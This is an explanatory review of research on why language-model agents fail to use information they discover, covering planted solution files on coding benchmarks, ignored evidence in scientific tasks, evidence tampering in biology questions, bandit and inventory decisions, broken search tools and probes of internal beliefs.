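On SWE-Bench, agents that had a dedicated file editor as well as a command line were less likely to interact with useful information they had discovered than agents with only a command line. The researchers tested two models, gpt-oss-120b and a Command A fine-tuned on software repairs, in two scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop and pass it the results. The editor lowered the rate of interaction given discovery in all four combinations. With gpt-oss-120b in the SWE-agent scaffold, the rate fell from 18 to 9 per cent, but with the tuned Command A in Terminus, it fell only from 23 to 20. Agents that opened the file did so at about the same point in the run with or without the editor, so the editor seems to have stopped some agents from looking at all rather than delaying them. The researchers conjecture that a model with an editing tool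 goes straight to editing out of habit, instead of first examining what is there.

The editor also raised the share of tasks passed in all four combinations, even though agents investigated less when they had it. This counts against the paper's claim that the settings that make agents most curious also make them perform best, although the claim fits the prompts the researchers tried.

More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b on two of the benchmarks. The model has three settings for how much it reasons before acting. From the lowest to the highest, its discovery rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 63 to 81 per cent and its interaction given discovery rose from 18 to 46 per cent, so reasoning improved its use of what it saw more than its chance of seeing it. On SWE-Bench, interaction rose from under 1 per cent to 17, but on AppWorld it stayed near zero at every setting.

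Prompts had a smaller effect. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29 per cent, and adding advice to be curious, or to reflect on the result of each command, raised it by only about another point. Telling it to investigate every file it discovered produced the 37 per cent in the table. This is the behaviour the researchers were counting, so the increase is weak evidence that the model had become more attentive to surprises in general. But the same prompt also produced the best results on the unmodified benchmark, 44.5 per cent compared with 40 per cent for the basic prompt.

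Fine-tuning an agent on the kind of task it will face doesn't always make it less attentive to useful information, and the evidence that it does comes mainly from AppWorld. The researchers trained one copy of Command A on a broad range of terminal tasks and another only on AppWorld's training tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy passed more tasks on a single attempt, 44 per cent against 35, but over ten attempts it interacted with the solution at least once in only 27 per cent of tasks, against 42 for the broadly trained copy. It also passed slightly fewer tasks at least once in ten attempts, which suggests that it kept trying the same approach. On SWE-Bench, however, training on software repairs raised interaction to 21 per cent, against 15 for the copy trained on terminal tasks.

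Engländer and colleagues suspect that the problem starts with the demonstrations agents learn from. In a successful demonstration, the expert usually looks for something, finds it and acts on it, so the learner sees few cases where an unexpected result changes the plan. The team's own training data may have made this worse, because they had gpt-oss-120b attempt each training task five times and kept only the shortest successful run, which tends to leave out detours. They did not compare these runs with longer demonstrations.

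The researchers tried three ways of training the behaviour directly: selecting demonstrations with inquisitive opening steps, removing files partway through a run and later restoring them, and inserting misleading steps from which the model had to recover. None of these increased interaction. They describe the attempts briefly and give no figures, so this is weak evidence about what better-designed training could achieve.

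### Whether the agents could use what they saw

An agent might not use the solution because it could not understand it. To check this, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b increasingly direct help on Terminal-Bench. In the middle two conditions in the table, the conversation included the solution's text, and there was no planted file to open.

| Change | Interaction, per cent | Attempts passed, per cent |
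|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 55.9 |
| Prompt to reflect when the file first appears | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Solution written into the model's first thought | – | 61.7 |
| Solution written into the task prompt | – | 76.3 |
| Instruction to find the file and run it | 95.0 | 81.7 |

The prompt to reflect only asked the model whether anything it had observed might be relevant to the task. It didn't mention the file, yet interaction with the file rose by 16 points. The model already had the clue and needed a reminder to think about it, though the reminder came from somebody who knew when to give it. When told plainly to run the file, the model nearly always did and passed about four-fifths of its attempts, so it could evidently use most of the solutions.

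The model also passed many more attempts when the solution was in the user's request than when the researchers inserted it as the model's own first thought. A model can fail even with a correct plan in the conversation if it gives the plan little weight.

We can use these figures to divide the loss roughly between production and use, if we count seeing the file as production. Suppose gpt-oss-120b could have passed 81.7 per cent of the attempts in which it saw the file, and its usual 44.5 per cent of the rest. It saw the file in 81 per cent of runs, so it would have passed about 75 per cent overall. It actually passed 56 per cent. On this estimate, it lost about 19 percentage points by not using the file and about 7 by not finding it. The estimate assumes that the tasks on which it missed the file were of average difficulty, which the study does not establish.

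### Was leaving the file alone honest?

The low interaction rates may reflect good conduct rather than inattention. A file called solution.sh looks very much like a leaked answer, and a developer may well want an agent to solve the task by its own work, so the agents may have avoided the file on purpose.

The researchers checked the agents' written reasoning for signs of this. For each run in which an agent saw the solution and left it alone, they gave a language model the agent's three steps after each sighting and asked it to pick one of five descriptions. It never found an agent rejecting the solution as a possible trap. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b wrote that it preferred its own approach in 4.9 per cent of these runs, and GLM-4.7 did so in 1.8 per cent. The figures for the other benchmarks were about the same or lower. In half of gpt-oss-120b's runs on Terminal-Bench, its reasoning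 never mentioned the solution, and in another 45 per cent it mentioned the solution but made no plan to look at it. On SWE-Bench, each model's reasoning left the solution out in at least 97 per cent of such runs.

The judge was GLM-4.7, so it was also classifying its own behaviour. The researchers checked 50 of its classifications and found the quoted evidence correct in every case, but this does not rule out shared blind spots. None of the five descriptions specifically covered a model thinking that opening the file would be cheating. A model might also have learned to avoid answer keys without ever writing down a reason, in which case reading its reasoning could not reveal the cause.

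Renaming the file gives better evidence. When the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs, almost as often as with solution.sh. Opening a README is not dishonest, and the prompt had told the model to look at every file, so honesty is a poor explanation for why the model passed over the solution on Terminal-Bench. It also fits badly with the finding that the model opened the file more often when it reasoned for longer, unless the extra reasoning made it less honest.

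The question remains open for AppWorld because the planted command was openly described as giving the answer, and the researchers did not try a more innocent description. The models almost never called it at any level of reasoning. In one trace, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among the available apps, between a notes app and an app for splitting bills, and then looked up phone contacts. That looks like inattention, though it is only one trace. Whether an agent should use such information also depends on the job. Someone who wants software repaired would be glad if the agent read a colleague's finished fix, but an examiner testing the agent's ability would not.

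### Unused evidence in scientific work

Outside an experiment of this kind, useful evidence arrives in pieces, and the agent has usually asked for it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents did with such evidence in eight areas of science and engineering. Some areas, such as molecular simulation, required the agent to carry out a known procedure, while others, such as working out a compound's structure from its spectra, required it to form and test hypotheses. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times and analysed the reasoning in 626 traces, the step-by-step records of single runs.

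The researchers turned each trace into a diagram. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement. It then drew links between steps, such as from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. The researchers could then search the diagrams for patterns. Evidence with no link to any later step counted as ignored, and a change of hypothesis after contrary evidence counted as a revision.

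By this method, 68 per cent of traces contained ignored evidence, and only 26 per cent contained a revision prompted by a refutation. In 71 per cent, the agent never revised a belief. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. It requested a list of possible structures and received 20, including the right one. It wrote that it could see several candidates, recalculated a property of the formula, and then guessed structures one by one without going back to the list.

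The 68 per cent is the share of traces that contain ignored evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored, and a single unused result appears to be enough for a trace to count. If an agent had a 95 per cent chance of using each result, and a run produced 22 results, the chance that it ignored at least one would also be 68 per cent (1 − 0.95²²). Agents in the study could call the model 20 to 40 times per task, so runs of that length would not be unusual. The annotation rules also classed every reply from a tool as evidence, including replies that nobody would need to use again.

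The breakdown by model and by domain supports this reading. Ignored evidence turned up in 81 per cent of traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77 per cent of those from GPT-4o and 35 per cent of those from gpt-oss-120b. (These figures come from a table in the paper's appendix; the text beside it gives 88 per cent for the first two.) Yet Claude performed best of the three and called tools the most. Ignored evidence was also most common in domains with a known procedure, at 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent where the agent had to test hypotheses, although agents did best in the domains with a known procedure. An agent that gathers more information will leave more of it unused, often without harm.

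The annotation method probably raised the count too. Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a use that came much later. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7 per cent of its annotations, but checking the links Claude drew is a weak test for links it missed. Claude was also one of the models under study.

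The low rate of revision needs similar care to interpret, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. A better sign of trouble is when evidence contradicts a hypothesis and the agent changes nothing, which happened in 23 per cent of Claude's traces and 24 per cent of GPT-4o's. In a related case, GPT-4o was setting up a simulation of silicon and mistook a folder for the file it needed. Several errors later, the simulation lost all its atoms. GPT-4o blamed this on heating the material too quickly and never returned to its mistake about the folder.

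Ríos-García and colleagues also started some runs by replaying steps from an earlier, successful run on the same task. In domains where the agent had to test hypotheses, one or two good opening steps gave little or no benefit, and the success rate rose clearly only when the agent received almost the whole successful run. Good early evidence was apparently not enough to lead the agent to a solution, though the first two steps of a run may not contain much evidence. Replaying almost all of a failed run in these domains reduced the success rate to 12 per cent or lower. Once the record contained a mistaken line of reasoning, agents seldom used the remaining steps to abandon it.

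### Changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes

A trace can't show whether a result affected an agent's answer. The agent may use a result without mentioning it again, or discuss its data at length and then give the answer it would have given without them. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether the data affected the answer by editing the data and running the agent again.

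They took 18 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark on single-cell biology, where the data record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they made three new versions of the data. The first only shuffled and renamed things that should not affect the answer. The second removed the evidence for the right answer, and the third reversed that evidence so that it supported a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to check which answer, if any, each version supported.

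One question was which gene marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. The researchers ran agents on this question 16 times, across six combinations of model and scaffold, and all 16 runs were correct. When they deleted PECAM1 from the data, all 16 still chose it, and only three reported that the question could not be answered from the data. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and chose it as "the only option left". When the researchers swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, so that PAX7 looked like the marker, only five runs switched to PAX7.

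To summarise such results, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy. Let a(E) be the agent's answer on the original data E, a(E₀) its answer when the evidence is missing, and a(E′) its answer when the evidence is reversed. Let c be the right answer and c′ the option that the reversed data support. Evidence-grounded accuracy is the probability that all of the following hold:

- a(E) = c
- a(E₀) ≠ a(E), or the agent reports that the data do not support an answer
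- a(E′) = c′

On the PECAM1 question, three of the 16 runs met all the conditions. The next table gives the results for all the questions as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Runs that followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
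| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The three Claude agents averaged 95 per cent accuracy but only 41 per cent evidence-grounded accuracy. Shuffling and renaming changed their answers no more often than running the same agent twice did, so they were not simply erratic. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it changed its answer, without saying why, when evidence was missing. If agents must explicitly report missing evidence, every model scores between 17 and 28 per cent. With only 18 questions, the differences between models are uncertain.

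Not all of the gap between 95 and 41 is bad use of information. When the researchers removed the evidence for the right option, the evidence against the other options usually remained. An agent that must choose one of four genes, and finds that three don't fit, has good reason to pick the fourth. It has used the data, but it gets no credit unless it also reports that evidence is missing. About one in five correct answers fit this pattern.

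The question format also gave agents no way to decline to answer. In about a third of the Claude runs, the agent stated that the data could no longer decide the question, but in 84 per cent of those runs it gave the original answer anyway. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the agents chose it in 57 per cent of runs with missing evidence and never with the original data. With the evidence missing, the share of credit they earned for the original answer fell from 77 to 31 per cent. Much of the apparent indifference to missing evidence therefore came from having to answer.

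Failures on reversed evidence are harder to explain away, because the data do support an answer. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. Letting them answer that the data were insufficient made less difference here, lowering the share of runs that kept the original answer from 30 to 21 per cent.

### How prior knowledge overrides data

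The Claude agents could answer 83 per cent of the questions without opening any data, so the data could add little. What they already knew may also explain why they resisted the reversed evidence. To test this, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions and replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code in both the data and the questions. The measurements stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recall what each gene was known for.

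With names removed, accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to guessing. Accuracy with data fell only from 94 to 91 per cent, so the agents could analyse the measurements. They followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39 to 69 per cent. The GPT agents changed in the same way. Removing names also removes other cues, so this doesn't prove that prior knowledge was the only cause, but it's hard to see what else could explain most of such a large change.

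An agent can find useful information and pass over it without any fault in its analysis. Suppose an agent is 97 per cent sure of PECAM1 before it opens a data file and gives each of the other three genes 1 per cent. It also believes that the file will point to the right gene nine times in ten and otherwise to one of the three wrong ones at random. If the file points to PAX7, the chance that PAX7 is right and the file points to it is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The chance that PECAM1 is right and the file wrongly points to PAX7 is 0.97 × 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.032. The agent should therefore still be about 77 per cent sure of PECAM1. If it sees only codes instead of gene names, it starts with 25 per cent on each option, and the same file should make it 90 per cent sure of the gene that the file points to.

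On this account, an agent that kept PECAM1 may have done the right thing, because PECAM1 really is the marker and the researchers had tampered with the file. The ideal decision-maker in the ten-door game likewise ignores the faulty lamp. Evidence-grounded accuracy measures whether an answer depends on the data supplied, not whether the agent made the best decision it could. For example, in one run Claude Sonnet 5 received data in which the researchers had moved the activity of a light-sensing gene from the eye's rod cells to its cones. It identified the contradiction, concluded that the data were mislabelled, and answered "rods" based on general biological knowledge, as a careful scientist might have done.

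Zhang and Li report that most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict with the data. An agent that had weighed the evidence and rejected it would be expected to tell the user. Established biology gives much less reason to distrust reversals that look ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, but the agents were only slightly more willing to follow these, doing so in 67 per cent of runs. Conflicts between data and accepted answers also arise without anyone editing a file. While choosing their questions, the researchers dropped four because the original data did not support the benchmark's answer, and in two of those a different gene fitted better.

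Another of their comparisons fits the explanation less well. If prior knowledge makes agents resist evidence, they should resist most on questions they can answer without data. Instead, they followed reversed evidence in 62 per cent of runs where their answer without data was correct, compared with 57 per cent of other runs. But the two groups of questions also differ in many other ways, so hiding the names on the same questions is a much better controlled comparison.

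In Austin and colleagues' bandit experiments, misleading names stopped a model from gathering evidence. In the biology experiments, the agents gathered and analysed the evidence but still based their answer on their prior belief.

Four further problems used synthetic genetic data, so the models had little to remember about them. When the researchers reversed these data, the Claude agents' answers changed to match in 53 per cent of runs, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed with each other (47 per cent). The agents' main weakness on these problems was the analysis itself. On one problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 from the original data and −1.87 from the reversed data, while the true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Its estimate followed the change in the data exactly but was too inaccurate to pass either time.

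Scoring can hide both kinds of failure, or even reward one of them. On the multiple-choice questions, the benchmark still counted the original answer as correct after the reversal, and an agent that followed the new data outscored one that ignored them only about one time in ten. A language model that graded the agents' analyses against the same key did no better. When the researchers told it that an agent's own analysis also had to support its answer, it ranked the agent that followed the data higher about four times in five.

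## Reaching the right conclusion and taking the wrong action

The knowing-doing gap appears when an agent finds the relevant facts, draws the right conclusion from them, and then takes the wrong action. The loss counts as a use shortfall, but better evidence or analysis would not reduce it, because the agent goes wrong after both. To measure the gap, researchers need a record of the agent's conclusion and an independent standard for what it should then have done.

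### Computing the right score and pressing another button

Schmied and colleagues, whose Gemma models tried so few of the buttons, also tested whether the 27B model could follow the UCB rule when told to. At each step, they prompted the model to write out the rule, compute a score for every button, and choose according to the scores. The model used a common version of the rule, in which a button's score is its average reward plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number on that button. The model again played 64 bandits for 50 steps each.

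The researchers counted a rationale as correct if the button with the highest score in the model's calculations also had the highest true score. They did not require exact values, because the model could only approximate logarithms and square roots. They classed the next press as optimal if it went to the button with the highest score. Any other press was classed as greedy if it went to the highest-scoring button among those already tried, and as other if it did not.

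In the example they print, the model had pressed two buttons 11 times in all.

| Button | Presses | Average reward, by the model's working | Score, by the model's working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Green | 7 | 0.92 | 1.47 |
| Each of the others | 0 | 0 | ∞ |

With those averages, the formula gives 1.58 for blue and 1.75 for green. The model's arithmetic was wrong, but it ranked the buttons correctly, with the untried ones highest. It wrote that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

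Here, a greedy action follows a correct rationale. The model ranked the buttons correctly, then misread the ranking in its next sentence and pressed a button based on that misreading. The gap is therefore between the working and the final conclusion rather than between the conclusion and the action.

Across all runs, 87 per cent of rationales were correct (an appendix gives 89). After a correct rationale, the model made the greedy choice 58 per cent of the time and the optimal choice 21 per cent of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent for greedy choices without explaining the difference. The 58 per cent figure is probably more reliable because it comes from the section that reports the measurement.

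A greedy press can differ from the optimal one only while some button is still untried, since otherwise the best of the tried buttons is the best of all. Every press in the 58 per cent therefore passed over an untried button. This makes the 87 per cent less impressive, because while any button is untried, the model can get the top of the ranking right just by giving that button an infinite score. One omission can also count many times. A model that tried nine of ten buttons in its first nine presses, and then followed the rule perfectly among those nine, would make 41 greedy presses out of 50, or 82 per cent. The gap is real, but the percentages count steps rather than separate mistakes. The failure also limits the information the model produces, since it never observes the untried button's reward.

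### Training on the model's own rationales

Schmied and colleagues tried to improve the models' decisions with reinforcement learning. The model wrote a rationale, chose an action and received the reward from the game. Training then increased the probability of the reasoning and actions that had earned more reward. The model lost 5 points for output without a valid action, and another term in the objective kept it close to its original version. The researchers trained the 2B and 9B models for 30,000 updates on bandits drawn from a pool of 512.

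Training reduced regret for both models. The 2B model's coverage of the buttons first dropped and then rose by about 12 percentage points. The model also became less likely to repeat the most frequent action in its history. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the share of such choices fell from 70 to 35 per cent, but the tendency remained strong after many more repetitions. Training also raised the 2B model's average score at noughts and crosses, where a win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent, and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program.

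The researchers say that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they report a measurement of the gap only for the untrained 27B model, not for the two models they trained. The trained models' higher rewards show that they made better decisions. But that improvement could have come from better reasoning or more willingness to try new buttons, even if the models were no more likely to press the button that their correct scores favored.

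Two further comparisons suggest that writing a rationale helps a model learn, but that with good enough examples it can learn the right action without one. When the 2B model had to answer without reasoning, reinforcement learning barely raised it to the level of the untrained model with reasoning. But when the researchers instead trained it to imitate examples of UCB's play, it came close to UCB's regret whether or not the examples included the calculations.

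### Diagnosing a disruption and mishandling the order

In a bandit, a known formula gives the standard for judging an action. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a more realistic task for which a program can still compute a good standard. An agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden factors affect its costs: demand, the health of its cheapest supplier, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality, and the state of the Suez Canal. Each week the agent reads noisy signs of these factors, such as how long ships are waiting for a berth. It then places an order and must give a written rationale. Shipping a unit costs about $4 by sea, which takes three weeks, or $15 by air, which delivers the following week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

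The hidden events in each of 50 scenarios were fixed in advance, so the agent's orders could not change them. Nearly all the useful information arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has little opportunity to fail by producing too little of it.

They compared each agent with two programs. One follows a fixed rule and ignores all the symptoms. Every week it orders enough to bring its total stock, including units in transit, up to about 93. The other program, the reference policy, sees only what the agent sees. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state, samples about 200 possible futures, and takes the action that is cheapest on average. An agent's skill score is

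(cost of the fixed rule − cost of the agent) ÷ (cost of the fixed rule − cost of the reference policy).

A score of 0 matches the fixed rule and a score of 1 matches the reference policy. In one scenario, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the fixed rule, Claude saved $562 of the $2,169 that reading the symptoms was worth, for a score of 0.26.

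A smaller model measured what the agents had noticed by reading each rationale and listing the factors described there as current problems. A period of trouble counted as detected once a rationale named the right factor.

| Model | Troubles detected, per cent | Average delay, weeks | Mean skill | Scenarios cheaper than the fixed rule | Shortages in diagnosed weeks, per cent | Shortages in undiagnosed weeks, per cent |
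|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34 | 19 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26 | 11 |

The last two columns cover only weeks in which some factor was actually in trouble. All four models detected about the same share of problems, usually in the week the problem began, but their costs differed widely. On average, Grok and DeepSeek did worse than the fixed rule, which doesn't use symptoms, although they named problems slightly sooner than the other two models. A few very bad scenarios pulled DeepSeek's average down. Its median skill was 0.15, and it beat the fixed rule in more than half the scenarios.

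Agents went wrong both by responding too little and by paying too much. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it ordered nothing and wrote that the 104 units in transit would last four to five weeks. Those units were delayed by the congestion it had just described. It was out of stock for four weeks in a row, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the congestion cleared.

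DeepSeek made the opposite mistake. It correctly diagnosed a canal closure, but then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew units in, and ordered another 80, though 117 were already on their way and customers bought about 20 a week. The closure lasted only two weeks, but DeepSeek still had to pay for the extra stock, and its skill score for the scenario was −1.45.

An agent that diagnoses a problem correctly must still decide how much protection to buy. Flying in a unit costs $15 and saves $20 if the unit would otherwise have been missing. If the agent has no later use for the unit, flying it in is worthwhile only when the chance of a shortage is above 75 per cent. Claude often overpaid in this way too. In each of the nine scenarios where its skill was below zero, it spent more on air freight than the entire gap between its cost and the fixed rule's, although about nine in ten of those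 air orders coincided with a real disruption. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87 per cent of the scenarios with a price spike it never fixed its freight rate, and in 63 per cent of those with a quality problem it never paid for an inspection, though it named these problems in its rationales. It still had the highest average skill, so those omissions may often have cost little. Deb and Krishnan did not break down the costs of DeepSeek and Grok, so the evidence that those two overpaid comes mainly from reading their traces.

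In scenarios with long disruptions, 34 to 43 per cent of correctly diagnosed weeks still ended in a shortage. This rate does not directly measure the gap between diagnosis and action, so Deb and Krishnan do not rank the models by it. Every model ran short more often in weeks it had diagnosed than in weeks it had missed, because severe weeks are both easier to notice and harder to supply. Even air freight takes a week to arrive, so an agent can do almost nothing to prevent a shortage in the week it notices the problem.

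The reference policy also has an advantage over the agents because it knows the true probability that each kind of trouble will start, continue or end, while the agents get only a description in words. For example, a congested port has an 85 per cent chance of staying congested the next week, up to a limit of eight weeks, but the prompt doesn't mention this. When Claude skipped an order in week 16 in the hope that the congestion would ease, it was wrong about the simulated world, but nothing in its instructions ruled that out. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from not knowing how the simulation works.

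Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents fail mostly at acting rather than at working out the hidden state. The detection scores don't fully support this, because they don't count false alarms. An agent that named all six factors every week would detect every problem immediately. Grok and DeepSeek may have been quick partly because they reported problems more readily, and responding to false alarms would raise their costs just as overreacting to real problems would. An agent also gets full credit for naming the port, even if it is badly wrong about how long the congestion will last.

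### Judging a tool useless and using it again

The decision to stop using a broken tool is simpler and easier to check. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required combining two facts, with ten paragraphs to search for each question. An agent had eight actions, one of which had to be its answer. In some runs, the search tool failed by returning irrelevant paragraphs from another question's collection. Some tools failed throughout, some recovered after one to three failures, and some began to fail partway through.

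After each result, the researchers asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful or useless, so the agent never saw the question. The models called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. But after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents then answered at most 7 per cent of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one, searching on the others until its actions ran out. It already knew enough to answer many of them, because it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

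The basic prompt left out both the limit on actions and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was not obviously a mistake. When the researchers added both, the three smallest models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, did answer, but mostly on their last action. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Waiting that long does no harm if extra searches have no downside. Stating the limit raised success about as much as, or more than, forcing an answer after five useless results.

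Waiting is harder to defend when each search reduces the payoff. The three smallest models waited until the deadline even when told that each call would subtract 0.05 from their payoff and a correct answer would add 1. After five useless results in a row, answering from memory succeeded about 16 per cent of the time for these models. No tool in the main experiment recovered after more than three failures, so two more searches would reduce the expected gain from 0.16 to 0.06. The agents didn't know how late a tool might recover, but an ideal decision-maker that knew what kinds of failure occur would stop searching.

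To find out what made agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step. They took the probability that an agent answered when it had judged every result useless, and subtracted the probability that it answered when it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The difference is positive if the agent stops because of an unbroken run of useless results, zero if it stops at a fixed step, and negative if it tends to answer once it has found something useful, which can be sensible.

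For the four open models without help, the difference was between −0.11 and −0.02. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt raised it to 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 for Qwen3-32B, but it stayed negative for the other two. The three smallest models did not base their stopping on the evidence even when the prompt showed a running count of their useless judgements, so losing count was not the only problem.

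The researchers then changed the program running the agent so that, after five useless results in a row, the agent could only answer. This guaranteed a positive difference, but it also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, averaged over the six kinds of tool behaviour.

Some agents could act on their judgements in other circumstances. When the researchers added a slower backup search tool and the main one failed throughout, the two Qwen3 models switched at the first useless result. The prompt had suggested switching, but this still shows that a judgement could change their next action when they had somewhere else to search. Without any help, Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, but it still used up its actions on 45 per cent of the questions where the five-result rule would have made it answer.

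Training and longer reasoning did not reliably solve the problem. Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to search and answer questions, kept searching to the end on 45 per cent of questions with a failing tool. Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97 per cent of such questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11 per cent with it off. But it also gave up too soon when the tool would have recovered after two failures, answering 47 per cent of those questions before seeing a genuine result.

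### Reading beliefs from the model's internal activity

These experiments rely on what models write. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, also tried to read beliefs from models' internal activity. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on repeated two-action games, a form of poker, and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the two-action games, the opponent chose action A with a fixed probability that the model could estimate from earlier rounds.

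The right choice depends on that estimate. Suppose the model gets 8 for playing A if the opponent plays A, and 2 if the opponent plays B. For playing B, it gets 4 if the opponent plays A and 5 if the opponent plays B. If the model believes the opponent plays A 70 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 for A and 4.3 for B, so it should play A. If it believes the opponent plays A 30 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is 3.8 for A and 4.7 for B, so it should play B.

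A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the hidden facts just before the model made its choice, and tested them on games not used in training. They also asked the models directly about the hidden facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' own reports for four of the five facts, including the opponent's strategy and the card it held.

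Part of the loss came from forming beliefs badly. When the models had to infer which of two types of opponent they faced, the probes were right more than 75 per cent of the time for the larger models if the inference took one step, but less than 65 per cent if it took two. The models also updated their beliefs less and less accurately as a game went on.

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the models would have earned by choosing the best action for the decoded belief. Those choices would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95 per cent of the two-action games. Llama's own play closed 34 per cent of the gap between choosing at random and responding perfectly to the opponent's true strategy, while acting on the decoded belief would have closed more than 97 per cent.

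The 95 per cent figure exaggerates the problem, because the calculation uses the probability a model gave each action. A model that gave the better action a 99 per cent chance would still count as beaten. The researchers also drew the payoffs at random, so in half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, B yields 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's action, and A yields 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to read the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent.

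The models also had to reply with a single letter, without writing any reasoning, and they favoured the letter A. When the better action was called A, a model often assigned it a probability above 90 per cent, but when it was called B, the probability was much lower and more variable. The models still favoured A after the labels were swapped. Stronger models may be less affected. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

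### Whether the recorded belief governs the action

One objection is that the belief a researcher records may not be the one that produces the action. The agent would then have two beliefs and be acting consistently on the unrecorded one. Deb and Krishnan partly answer this objection by treating a stated belief as a lower bound on the information the model has. This accounts for a model that tracks a problem without mentioning it, but not for one whose written diagnosis has no effect on its order.

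In the tool study, the recorded judgement came from a copy of the conversation, so it might have played no part in the agent's own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the judgements that the open models wrote as they worked. These agreed with the separate ones at 87 to 96 per cent of decision points. After stating five judgements of "useless" in a row, the agents gave an answer on at most 0.4 per cent of questions, except for Qwen3-32B, which did so on 6 per cent. The gap between judgement and action is therefore not just a product of asking the extra question.

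A model can call the last result useless and still expect the next one to help. The researchers therefore also asked the models how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, which may be why it kept searching. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443. These two models' actions therefore conflicted even with their beliefs about which choice was more likely to succeed, the beliefs that matter most to the decision.

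Sobotka and colleagues tested how much decoded beliefs influence actions by shifting the models' internal activity in the direction the probe associated with a different belief. They then checked whether the choices moved towards those the model made when that belief was true. In the two-action games, this happened in about 70 per cent of trials, where chance would give 50. For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was close to chance. The decoded belief seems to have a small effect on the action.

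Sobotka and colleagues argue that the gap would remain even if the probe picked up only part of a richer representation that governs the choice. The accurate information is present when the model chooses, in a form that later parts of the network can easily read. If that representation makes poor use of it, the model is failing to turn available information into good actions, which is what they mean by the gap. Their payoff comparison also doesn't depend on how the probe relates to the model's own computation, and it gives the same pattern for beliefs that the models stated in words.

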